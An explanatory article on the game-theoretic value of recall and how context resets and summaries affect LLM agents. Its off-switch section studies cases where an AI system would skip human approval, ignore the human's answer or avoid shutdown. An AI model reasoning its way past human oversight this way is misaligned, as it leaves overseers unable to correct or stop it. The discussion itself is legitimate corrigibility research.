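Losses from absentmindedness can grow very fast. Suppose an agent must go left five times and then right five times to win a prize, and its memory resets after every move. Its best strategy is to choose at random each time, so it wins about once in 1,024 attempts, while an agent with recall always wins.

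The bound for chance moves is the largest number of outcomes, *b*, that a single deterministic plan can lead to, depending on chance. The payoff of the best plan with recall is a sum of at most *b* contributions, one from each outcome, so the largest contribution is at least 1/*b* of the total. A forgetful agent that is not absentminded can aim for the outcome that contributes most and ignore the rest. It therefore gets at least 1/*b* of the payoff with recall, so the value of recall is at most *b*.

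Forgetting can reduce an agent's expected payoff by the full factor of *b*. Suppose an agent sees the roll of a die, names the number, forgets it and has to name it again, winning 1 if it is right both times. It always wins with recall, but only one time in six without it. However, *b* depends only on the tree, not on what the agent forgets, so it would still be 6 if the agent remembered the roll perfectly and recall had nothing to add.

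When a problem involves both chance and absentmindedness, the bounds multiply. In the example with the hidden coin, chance contributes a factor of 2 and absentmindedness a factor of 4, for a bound of 8. The true value is 9/4. The bounds are most useful when they are small, because they then show that better memory can't be worth much.

### If the agent does not follow the best plan

All these figures assume that the agent follows its best plan, with or without recall. If its selves choose separately, there may be several equilibria, and the value of recall depends on which ones we compare. It is never below 1 if we compare the best equilibria, but it can be arbitrarily close to zero if we compare the worst. For example, the label on the gardener's bed lowered the payoff in his worst equilibrium from 10 to 1, so the value of recall was 1/10.

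In some problems, even the worst equilibrium achieves at least half the payoff of the best plan. Suppose each self searches one area of a forest, areas may overlap, and the payoff is the total ground covered. Selves that cannot recall where the others went may search the same ground twice. But in any equilibrium, each self adds at least as much new ground, meaning ground no other self covers, as it would by switching to its part in the best plan. Added up across the selves, the new ground from these switches would be at least the ground that the best plan covers and the equilibrium misses. The selves' actual additions sum to at most the total ground they cover, so the missed ground cannot exceed the covered ground, and the best plan covers at most twice as much as the equilibrium.

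*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* takes this method from work on the price of anarchy, which measures how much a group loses when its members act separately. For example, if an equilibrium achieves at least half the best plan's payoff, the value of recall is at most twice the limit given by the bounds for chance and absentmindedness.

### Deciding what to remember

An agent that cannot have perfect recall may still be able to remember a few extra distinctions. Suppose a repairer sees which of six equally likely faults a machine has, but will forget it before choosing a toolkit. Each of the four kits repairs three faults: {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5}, {4, 5, 6} and {1, 5, 6}. With no reminder, she can repair the machine half the time.

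Now suppose she can leave herself a red or a green tag. If red means fault 1, 2 or 3 and green means 4, 5 or 6, she can always choose the right kit. If red means an odd-numbered fault and green an even-numbered one, no kit repairs more than two of the three faults under either colour, so she succeeds only two times in three. Both schemes store one bit, but the first doubles her payoff and the second raises it by a third.

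With six faults, the repairer can find the best scheme by trial. For large problems, *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* proves that choosing the best splits of the information sets is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. The proof uses a puzzle like the repairer's, in which one must choose from given groups of three so that every item is covered exactly once. The problem remains hard even if the agent can look up the best payoff under any scheme without computing it, because there are too many schemes to check.

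### The largest gain over all payoffs

The repairer knows what each repair is worth to her. When the payoffs are not yet known, Berker and colleagues consider every possible set of nonnegative payoffs and take the largest ratio that a given refinement could produce. If this ratio is small, the extra information can never be worth much, whatever the payoffs turn out to be. Their analysis assumes that the agent is not absentminded.

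The paper's first example is economist George Akerlof's market for lemons, in which buyers know less about a car than its seller does. Suppose a car is equally likely to be sound or a lemon, and a perfect inspection would tell the buyer which. If buying a sound car or declining a lemon has a payoff of 1, and a mistake has a payoff of 0, her expected payoff is 1/2 without the inspection and 1 with it. The ratio is 2, the highest that any nonnegative payoffs can give.

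The limit holds only for nonnegative payoffs, so it does not apply to the buyer who stood to gain or lose $1,000. She thought the car had a 0.6 probability of being sound, so a perfect inspection would have raised her expected payoff from $200 to $600, a ratio of 3, which exceeds the limit. If we add $1,000 to every payoff to make them all nonnegative, the inspection still gains her $400, but it raises her expected payoff from $1,200 to $1,600, a ratio of 4/3.

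To find the largest ratio in general, Berker and colleagues draw a *conflict graph*:

1. Choose a plan that uses the extra information, and draw a point for each outcome it might lead to.
2. Join two points if reaching them requires different actions at the same original information set.
3. Look for sets of points with no two joined, known as independent sets. These are exactly the sets of outcomes that a single plan could reach without the extra information.

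The plan is to buy the car if it is sound and decline if it is a lemon. This gives two points, and a line joins them because a buyer who has not inspected the car has to do the same thing in both cases.

Each point gets a weight of zero or more, chosen so that no independent set has a total weight above 1. The largest total weight the points can have under this rule is the graph's *fractional chromatic number*. A point's weight stands for the outcome's payoff multiplied by its probability under chance. The informed plan collects the weight of every point, while an uninformed plan collects at most the weight of one independent set, which is no more than 1. The total weight is therefore the ratio between them. Berker and colleagues prove that the largest possible gain equals the highest fractional chromatic number among the conflict graphs of all informed plans. For the car, each point can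 have a weight of 1, so the largest possible gain is a factor of 2.

The value of recall can also be a stranger number, as in this story, which has the structure of their five-cycle example. Five houses stand in a ring, with a checkpoint between each pair of neighbours. Someone picks a house at random and shows it to the agent, who then forgets it. At each of the two checkpoints beside that house, a guard asks the agent which of the two adjacent houses it was shown. The agent wins 1 if it answers correctly both times, but at each checkpoint it knows only where it is standing.

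With recall, the agent always wins. Without recall, it needs a fixed answer for each checkpoint. To win when the house is number 1, it must answer "1" at both checkpoints beside it, so it loses when the house is number 2 or 5. It can win for at most two houses, which must not be neighbours, so its best average is 2/5. The value of recall is 1 ÷ (2/5) = 5/2.

The conflict graph is a ring of five houses, each joined to its two neighbours. No independent set has more than two houses, so each house can have a weight of 1/2, for a total of 5/2. Five pairs of houses are not neighbours, and for each of these pairs some plan wins for both houses. Each house belongs to two of the pairs, so an agent that picks one of the five plans at random wins for each house with probability 2/5. Whatever the houses are worth, the agent can therefore expect 2/5 of what it would get with recall, so no other weights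 give a larger total.

If the agent already has perfect recall, the answer for perfect information is the size of the largest group of outcomes that all conflict with one another, so it is always a whole number. In the ring, the largest such group has two members, but the answer is 5/2. Forgetting can therefore create patterns of conflict that never arise for an agent that remembers everything it has seen.

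### How hard these values are to compute

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* shows that the value of recall is NP-hard to compute, even when the payoffs are known. The difficulty is in the ratio's denominator, the payoff from the forgetful agent's best plan. Fast methods can find the best plan under perfect recall, but none is known for an arbitrary forgetful agent.

When the payoffs are open, Berker and colleagues find a difference between perfect information and recall. Deciding whether perfect information could multiply an agent's payoff by at least a given number is *NP-complete*. Anyone given a suitable informed plan can quickly confirm that the answer is yes, but finding such a plan is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. In practice, SAT solvers, programs that search for ways to satisfy a large set of logical conditions, often handle such problems well.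 Estimating the value is also hard. Unless every NP problem has a fast solution, no fast method can guarantee an answer better than about 63 per cent of the true value in all cases.

The calculation is manageable when the agent confuses only a few nodes at a time. Berker and colleagues give a method that requires computation growing like (1 + *a*)^*s* for an information set with *s* nodes and *a* actions. With two actions, (1 + *a*)^*s* is 27 for three nodes but about 3.5 billion for twenty.

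The same question about recall is *Σ₂ᵖ-complete*, one level higher in complexity. The question is whether there is a plan with recall, and a set of payoffs, such that every plan without recall falls short by the given factor. Someone who has found a promising plan with recall still has to show that every plan without recall falls short, which is itself a hard problem. Berker and colleagues conclude that SAT solvers cannot be applied to the value of recall as they can to perfect information. This conclusion assumes that the two classes of problem differ, as most computer scientists believe.

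These results concern the worst cases, and a particular tree may be easy, as the ring of houses was. For a large tree with no helpful structure, though, anyone measuring the value of memory will usually have to settle for a bound or calculate the ratio for the payoffs the agent is most likely to face.

### When other players know about the memory

Better recall never hurts a lone planner, but when there are other players it can leave everyone worse off. In an example from *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, Alice can trust an investment bot called Bobble with her money or walk away. If she trusts it, a free trial is followed by a real investment, and Bobble can cooperate or cheat in each.

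| | Bobble gets | Alice gets |
|---|---|---|
| Alice walks away | 0 | 0.1 |
| Bobble cheats in the trial | 0 | 0.2 |
| Bobble cooperates, then cheats | 3 | 0 |
| Bobble cooperates twice | 2 | 1 |

Suppose Bobble can't tell the trial from the real investment. If it cooperates with probability *p* each time, its expected payoff is 2*p*² + 3*p*(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − *p*², which rises until *p* reaches 1. So Bobble always cooperates, Alice trusts it, and Bobble gets 2 while Alice gets 1. With perfect recall, Bobble would cooperate in the trial and then take her money. Alice foresees this and walks away, so Bobble gets 0 and Alice gets 0.1. The value of recall for Bobble is its payoff with perfect recall divided by its payoff without it, or 0/2 = 0.

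Bobble could still behave as if it had forgotten, but Alice has no reason to expect that it will. The harm depends on her knowing about its memory. If Bobble gained recall in secret, she would keep trusting it, and it would get 3.

More recall can also help greatly in games with opponents. Teammates who share a payoff but cannot talk are like one player who forgets, at each member's turn, what the others have seen. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* uses this similarity to restate, in terms of recall, a result by Celli and Gatti, who found games against a single opponent in which communication multiplies a team's payoff by half the number of outcomes in the game tree.

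Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, ask what players could gain by forgetting on purpose and proving it. They imagine a pill that erases chosen memories, and other players can see who takes it. One of their examples, adapted from Wei Dai, is a shopkeeper who sells to the same customer on two days. The customer values the product at the same amount on both days, and that amount is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

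If the shopkeeper remembers the first day, a purchase tells him that the customer values the product highly, and he raises the price. The customer expects this and is more reluctant to buy. In equilibrium, the first-day price is 0.3. The second-day price is 0.6 if the customer bought on the first day and 0.3 otherwise. Only customers with a value of at least 0.6 buy on the first day, so the shopkeeper earns 0.9 from each of them, 0.3 from each customer with a value between 0.3 and 0.6, and nothing from the rest. His average is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45. If he forgets the customer overnight, he charges 0.5 on both days and sells half the time, for an average of 0.5. Remembering therefore costs him a tenth of his revenue. A binding promise to keep the price at 0.5 would earn him the same as forgetting, so forgetting is useful here because it substitutes for commitment.

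Forgetting sometimes helps only when a whole group does it. In another of Schlegel and Sun's stories, a gang kills anyone who offers it too little, because its reputation makes the next victim pay more. One business owner who forgets the killings gains nothing, since the gang still wants to intimidate the others. If all the owners forget, and the gang sees them do it, there is an equilibrium in which they offer little and the gang accepts.

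### Inspecting information before paying for it

Forgetting can also make it possible to sell information. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a buyer wants to inspect information before she pays for it, but once she has inspected it, she has it and need not pay. Suppose a report is equally likely to be worth $100 or nothing to her, and a seller with a valuable report will not accept less than $60. If she buys unseen, she will offer at most $50, so the seller of a valuable report will refuse and only worthless reports will remain on sale. If the seller lets her read the report first, she can leave with what she has learned without paying.

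Now suppose she can bind herself to forget the report unless she pays. The seller lets her read it and asks for $80. If it is valuable, she gains $20 by paying and nothing by refusing, so she pays. If it is worthless, she declines and forgets it. On average she gains $10 from a trade that would not otherwise have happened. In Schlegel and Sun's version, the buyer pays before reading and gets her money back if she rejects the information and takes the pill, so the seller does not have to trust her to pay afterwards.

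A promise to forget is worth nothing if the buyer can keep a copy of the information or pass it on before she forgets it. Schlegel and Sun suggest that software could make such a promise credible by running inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor. Outsiders can verify which program is running there, but even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read its data. Schlegel and Sun also cite attacks that recovered secrets from traces such as the timing of memory access. A seller would therefore have to weigh the price against the chance that the buyer's software keeps the information.

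## Applying the tests to AI systems that reset their context

Most AI agents forget because they run out of room, unlike software that deliberately deletes a report to reassure its seller. At each step of a task, a language-model agent sends a language model the text of everything that has happened so far, including its instructions, the files it has opened and its own earlier replies. The model writes the next step, and a program carries it out and adds the result to the text. The model keeps no other record of the task between steps, so the agent forgets whatever drops out of the text unless it can look it up again.

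### How agents lose and keep information

A model's *context window* is all the text it can refer to at once, including the reply it is writing. Developers measure its size in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As of October 2026, Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a window of one million tokens for the company's recent Claude models, such as Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and 200,000 tokens for the others. If the input is longer than the window, Anthropic's servers reject the request, so an agent on a long task needs a way to shorten its text.

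One way to reset part of an agent's context is to delete old tool results, the text returned when the agent runs a search or opens a file. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a method whose version number dates it to September 2025. By default, the method starts once the context exceeds 100,000 tokens. It deletes the oldest results first, replaces each with placeholder text, and keeps the three most recent tool uses. The agent's own requests stay visible unless the developer chooses to clear them too.

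Another way is *compaction*, in which a model summarises the conversation and the summary replaces it. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a version from January 2026 that does this at 150,000 tokens by default, though the developer can lower the figure to 50,000. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends a newer version, from September 2026, in which the developer's program decides when to ask for a summary and can keep the most recent exchanges word for word. OpenAI offers a similar feature and says its server can compact the text in the middle of a response and then carry on. Sample code in OpenAI's *Compaction* sets the threshold at 200,000 tokens. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, starts compacting at 90 per cent of the context window by default (UK AISI's *Compaction*), as does Docker's agent (Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction*).

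Summaries can be very short. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent that has analysed 52 files goes from a history of nearly 100,000 tokens to a summary of two or three thousand.

An agent can also start a new session from notes. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, loads files of instructions and notes at the start of every conversation. In an example from Anthropic, a project's notes take up 1,800 tokens, while opening a single source file takes 2,400. Anthropic advises keeping the notes under 200 lines. The new session starts without anything the agent learned earlier but didn't record in the notes or the project's own files.

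Finally, a developer can run several copies of a model at once, each with its own context window, and one copy may take over from another. In its standard instructions for one type of summary, Anthropic asks the model to write for itself "or another instance of yourself".

### Applying the tests

The mapping that follows is an application of the theory, not a claim by the developers, who do not describe their products in terms of possibility sets or recall. The refinement test suits these systems because it needs no payoffs. Berker and colleagues point out that payoffs can be hard to specify when language models are involved and may change from one context to another.

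Deleting tool results fails the refinement test. Afterwards, the agent cannot distinguish two states that differ only in what an old result contained, so there is some decision for which opening one more file would hurt it. But the agent can usually see that it made a request and that the result is gone, so it knows, like the coin-watcher, that it once had the information. It can often look again, which the coin-watcher cannot, and then it loses at most the time and effort of repeating the search. It cannot recover an error message that appeared once or a web page that has since changed.

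Because the system deletes the oldest results first, this memory is close to the ordered kind that protects an agent from the harm of reading its memory at face value, but it is not quite ordered in Geanakoplos's sense. Deletion starts at a certain number of tokens, so the number of results that survive depends on how long the earlier ones were. Two histories might have the same last five results, yet the agent could see all five in one and only three in the other. This breaks the condition that an agent should remember the same things whenever they turned out the same way. An agent that can see how many results are missing could take this into account, but the theorem guarantees nothing for an agent that ignores it.

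Summaries can do more damage because they need not leave a placeholder for what they omit. Suppose an agent is testing software modules and its summary lists only the faults it has found. If module 1 does not appear, the later system cannot tell whether the agent tested it and found no faults or never tested it, so it does not know whether it still has to run that test. If the agent did test the module, a fact has been lost. If it did not, historical negative introspection fails, because the agent did not know that module 1 was sound, but the later system considers it possible that the agent knew.

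Whether this happens depends partly on the summary instructions. Under the January 2026 instructions in Anthropic's documentation, the model is to record anything helpful, including the state of the task, next steps and what it has learned. Under the longer instructions for summaries produced within a developer's own program, it is also to record approaches that did not work, and why. Neither set includes an explicit request for tests that found nothing wrong. A careful summary might list them as completed work, but a passed test is not a failed approach, and a model writing a concise summary could easily leave it out.

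Developers using OpenAI's compaction feature cannot read the summary to see what survives a reset. Fetch Rewards' *Experiment Report*, which the shopping-rewards company wrote about its AI assistant, notes that the compacted items are encrypted. Developers have to question the agent after the reset instead.

Some resets could even make an agent absentminded. If a tool request is still waiting for its result when one of Anthropic's summaries starts, the software deletes the request first, and the model makes it again later if it still needs to. Reading a file twice does no harm. But if the request was for a payment that went through anyway, the agent faces the same decision again without knowing that it has faced it before, like the driver at his second exit. Unlike the driver, the agent may be able to find out, by checking a bank statement before paying.

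Parallel copies resemble the selves of a forgetful agent, since each acts without knowing what the others have seen. Suppose two copies have to search ten log files and each has room for five. If each picks five at random, each has a one-half chance of missing any given file, so both miss it a quarter of the time and together they cover 7.5 files on average. If they agree beforehand that one takes the first five and the other the last five, they cover all ten, as they would with shared memory.

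### Whether to open one more log file

The following example shows when an agent should refuse free information because its context will soon be summarized. A service has a fault in one of six modules, each equally likely to be the cause. Modules 1, 2 and 3 read data, and modules 4, 5 and 6 write it. The agent has tested modules 1, 2, 4 and 5 and found no fault, so the fault is in module 3 or module 6. It can repair one module, and it receives a payoff of 1 if that module was faulty and 0 otherwise.

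A log file would show whether the service failed while reading or writing. The file is free to open but 20,000 tokens long. The agent's context is already at 140,000 tokens, and the server will summarise it at 150,000.

| What happens | Modules the agent still suspects | Chance of repairing the fault |
|---|---|---|
| It leaves the log closed and repairs a module now | 3 and 6 | 1/2 |
| It reads the log, and the summary keeps the clean tests | 3 or 6, whichever the log points to | 1 |
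| It reads the log, and the summary drops the clean tests | All three that read, or all three that write | 1/3 |

If the summary keeps the clean tests, the log is worth 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 to the agent. If the summary drops them, the log is worth 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6. Let ε be the probability that the summary drops them. The value of reading is then

(1 − ε)/2 − ε/6 = 1/2 − 2ε/3,

so the agent should refuse only if ε is above 3/4. The log is so useful when combined with the earlier tests that even an unreliable summary is worth risking.

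This assumes that the agent can repair the module in its remaining 10,000 tokens. If the repair needs more, the agent's context will be summarized whether or not it opens the log. If the summary drops the clean tests, an agent that hasn't read the log will suspect all six modules and have a 1/6 chance of being right. Reading the log raises that chance to 1/3. If the summary keeps the clean tests, reading the log raises the chance from 1/2 to 1. So when a reset is unavoidable, the agent gains nothing by refusing the log.

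An agent also needs to know when its context is about to be summarized. According to Anthropic, only two of its models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, automatically receive a running count of the context space they have left. An agent without this count or another warning cannot weigh the risk. The developer, who sets the threshold for summarizing and writes the summary instructions, may then have to decide for it.

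### Measuring what long contexts lose

A model can also miss information that is still in its window. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the number of tokens grows, an effect known as context rot. Claude World's *Claude Opus 4.6*, an article on a third-party site, reports results on MRCR v2, which tests whether a model can retrieve particular items from a very long text. With a million tokens, Opus 4.6 scored 76 per cent and Sonnet 4.5 18.5 per cent. Anthropic has released several newer models since, so these scores are better evidence of how much models can differ than of how well current ones perform.

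The scores may also overstate how well memory works in practice. The prompt in a retrieval test specifies which item to find, but an agent at work has to realise for itself that something it read hours ago is relevant to the current step.

A developer deciding whether to load a long document needs to know how much it would increase the chance of missing an earlier finding. To work that out, the developer needs the score for the shorter text as well as the score of 76 per cent at a million tokens. The developer can then weigh the difference against the value of what the document adds, as with the two bits.

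A conversation can fail when its text grows too long. When Fetch Rewards tested its shopping assistant with GPT-5 mini, the conversation failed at the seventh turn, at about 272,000 input tokens. The company later tested OpenAI's compaction with GPT-5.4, which has a window of one million tokens. But an agent can continue smoothly after a summary and still have lost information it needs, so testing whether it can continue is not enough.

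Neither kind of test measures whether a model would refuse information that would hurt it, but an experiment based on the log-file problem could. Half the agents would learn that their summary keeps clean tests, and half that it drops them. If the agents understand their memory, the second group should open the log less often. Deducting a few points for leaving the log closed would show how much they would give up to avoid opening it. The experiment should also include a group whose context is summarized whether or not they open the log, since those agents ought to open it. Without this group, an agent could score well just by avoiding long files.

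### When someone wants the agent to forget

A reset can also be deliberate. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) gives the example of a medical AI system that looks for suitable blood donors. People may not want to tell it their HIV status or medical history unless its designers have made it delete what it learns about those it turns down. The same paper mentions testing AI agents in simulated environments. A designer may want to limit an agent's memory there too, because an agent that recalled earlier tests might learn to recognise the next one. Schlegel and Sun add the case of an auctioneer who provably forgets the losing bids and so cannot exploit them later.

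In these cases, forgetting has both a drawback and a benefit. If the medical system forgets a candidate it has rejected, it may have to ask him the same questions when he applies again, but more people are willing to answer because it forgets. Unless we model other people as players, the value of recall measures only the drawback, because it holds their behaviour fixed.

Levy and Szentes (2025) study this sort of design in *Information design for AI proxies under imperfect recall*. A proxy is an AI system that acts on someone's behalf, and information design is the choice of what a decision-maker gets to see. According to Berker and colleagues, Levy and Szentes consider proxies whose memory can be erased between periods, and they establish a revelation principle.

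In economics, a revelation principle shows that a simple scheme can achieve whatever a complicated one can, so a designer need only consider simple schemes. Often the simple scheme just recommends an action to each participant. If such a principle held for an agent with resets, the designer could decide what each later version of the agent should do and tell it that, instead of comparing every possible set of notes.

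### The off-switch game

The value of information also matters in an argument about whether AI systems will let people switch them off. In the *off-switch game*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and co-authors proposed in 2017, an AI system is considering a plan but is unsure how much a human would like the result. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. The human knows what she wants, so she allows the plan if it is good for her and otherwise switches the system off.

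Let u be the plan's value to the human, which the AI system also aims to maximise. Acting at once is worth the average of u, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the system waits, it receives u when u is positive and 0 otherwise, so waiting is worth the average of max(u, 0). Waiting provides free information, so by Good's theorem it is worth at least as much as acting at once or switching off.

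Suppose the plan is worth 5 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 4 − 2 = 2. Waiting for the human to decide is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4, because she stops the plan whenever it is bad. The system therefore gains 2 by waiting. If it were certain that the plan was good, it would gain nothing.

Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an AI system might not wait, either because it doesn't value learning or because it does but isn't certain that it will learn what people prefer.

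A system could fail to value learning if, like Ann before the coin tosses, it doubts that it will respond well to what it learns. A context reset could give an AI system grounds for such doubt, though the following example is an illustration and not Neth's. Suppose the human approves a plan on condition that the system deletes only files from last year. Before it acts, a summary shortens this to "user approved the deletion", and the system deletes everything, for a payoff of −10. Let ε be the probability that the condition gets lost. Waiting is now worth

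0.8 × [5(1 − ε) − 10ε] = 4 − 12ε.

If ε is above 1/6, this is less than the 2 it expects from carrying out the limited plan before any summary. A system that knew this about itself would have a reason not to ask.

The second reason is that the human's answer may be wrong. Suppose she errs with probability h, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 4(1 − h) − 2h = 4 − 6h, and the system does better to act at once if h is above 1/3. Good's theorem still holds, because hearing her answer does no harm if the system is free to ignore it. At h = 0.4, such a system would ignore the answer and expect 2, the same as without it. The loss comes from letting an unreliable answer decide, but an off switch that the system is free to ignore is of little use to the human.

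Private information can give an AI system a reason not to wait for a human's decision, even if the human makes no mistakes. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues drop the assumption that the human knows everything the system knows. They find that a system assisting a perfectly rational human will then sometimes avoid being switched off. The human makes the best decision she can with what she has seen, but the system may have seen something that would change her mind.

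One reply to Neth in defence of the off-switch game is that waiting can still be the better choice, even if it is no longer guaranteed to be. In the example, with a 5 per cent chance of forgetting the condition, waiting is worth 3.4, against 2 for acting at once. This reply is fair, but it makes the system's deference depend on the numbers. Acting at once could become the better choice if the plan were more valuable, the summary less reliable or the human less careful.

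Another reply is that designers can build a system that is certain it will respond correctly to what it learns. Neth's general argument counts against this, because the system would stay certain even after evidence that its reasoning had gone wrong. It seems better to make the lapse impossible than to make the system ignore it. If the human's approval starts a program that deletes last year's files and nothing else, the condition cannot get lost in a summary, and the 4 is secure.

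A designer could also build in a rule that the system must wait for permission, without relying on the value of information. Neth's objection doesn't apply to such a rule. The off-switch game was appealing, though, because the system's goal of helping would lead it to defer, and a designer who relies on a rule alone loses that advantage.

### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy for an incomplete summary is to record the checks that found nothing. In the log-file example, the line "modules 1, 2, 4 and 5 tested, no fault" is enough. Developers can ask for such lines in their own summary instructions. But in Anthropic's system these instructions completely replace the standard ones, so a developer who writes only "list every test, including those that found nothing" no longer asks for the state of the task and the next steps.

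A record of this kind should distinguish between a fault, a clean test and no test. It should also include when the agent ran each test, because a module that passed may fail after someone changes it. A stale record can be worse than none because it can lead the agent to rule out the true state. On a long task, the list of clean tests may grow too long to keep, and the agent must then choose again what to forget.

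Telling the later system how its summary works is less effective. Suppose a package has a 10 per cent chance of being faulty, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the agent tested it before the reset. The tests are always right, but the summary lists only faults. Releasing a sound package gains 1, releasing a faulty one loses 15, and holding it back gains nothing. The later system finds no entry for the package.

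| What the later system does | How it treats a missing entry | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes that no entry means no test | 10 per cent risk, so it holds the package back | 0 |
| Knows that the summary lists only faults | 5.3 per cent risk, so it releases the package | 0.15 |
| Has a full record of tests | Releases tested packages, holds back untested ones | 0.45 |

A system that knows the rule can draw the right conclusion from a missing entry, but it still cannot tell whether the package passed its test or was never tested. Knowing the rule does prevent the worse mistake of taking every missing entry to mean "tested and sound". If releasing a faulty package lost 30 instead of 15, a system that made this mistake would lose 0.6 on average, while one that knew the rule would hold the package back and lose nothing.

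The rule is also hard to state when a language model writes the summary. A model may list clean tests in one summary and leave them out of the next, depending on how much else there is to report. The developer would have to measure how often this happens and give the later system that figure.

An agent can deal with displacement directly by saving its findings before it reads more. Anthropic lets developers combine the deletion of tool results with a memory tool, which stores files outside the context window. When the text nears the deletion threshold, the model receives a warning and can save what it needs. UK AISI explains that Inspect can give a similar warning before compaction. If the agent in the example saves the clean tests, it can open the log and still be certain of repairing the right module.

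This remedy relies on the agent to recognise what it will need, which is easy when it knows which question it has to answer but hard when a later step may raise a new one. The saved file is also no help if the agent does not know it exists or does not think to open it. Developers can reduce the risk by exempting some tools so that their results are never deleted, though this leaves less room for everything else. Anthropic advises that summaries are a poor fit for tasks that depend on precise details from early in a conversation or on the exact state of many variables.

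A developer can also choose when the reset happens. In an example from Anthropic, the program requests a summary at natural boundaries, such as after a set number of customer-support tickets. Forgetting a ticket's details does little harm once the agent has finished with it. This works less well when tickets are connected, such as when several customers report the same fault in different words.

The remaining remedy is to settle on a plan before the reset. Before opening the log, the agent can write: "If the log shows a failed read, repair module 3. If it shows a failed write, repair module 6." It will then repair the right module even if it forgets every test it has run. For this decision, the instruction is as good as a full record and shorter. It has to survive the summary, so the agent should put it in a file or the developer should add it back afterwards, which Anthropic's system allows.

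The plan covers only what the agent foresaw. If the log shows that the service failed before it read or wrote anything, the instruction doesn't apply, and without a record of the tests the later system has to start again. The later system may also have no apparent reason to follow the instruction, because it no longer has the results that explain why module 3 was chosen over module 1. Adding "because modules 1, 2, 4 and 5 passed their tests" takes a few more tokens, but it gives that reason and preserves the results in case the plan fails.
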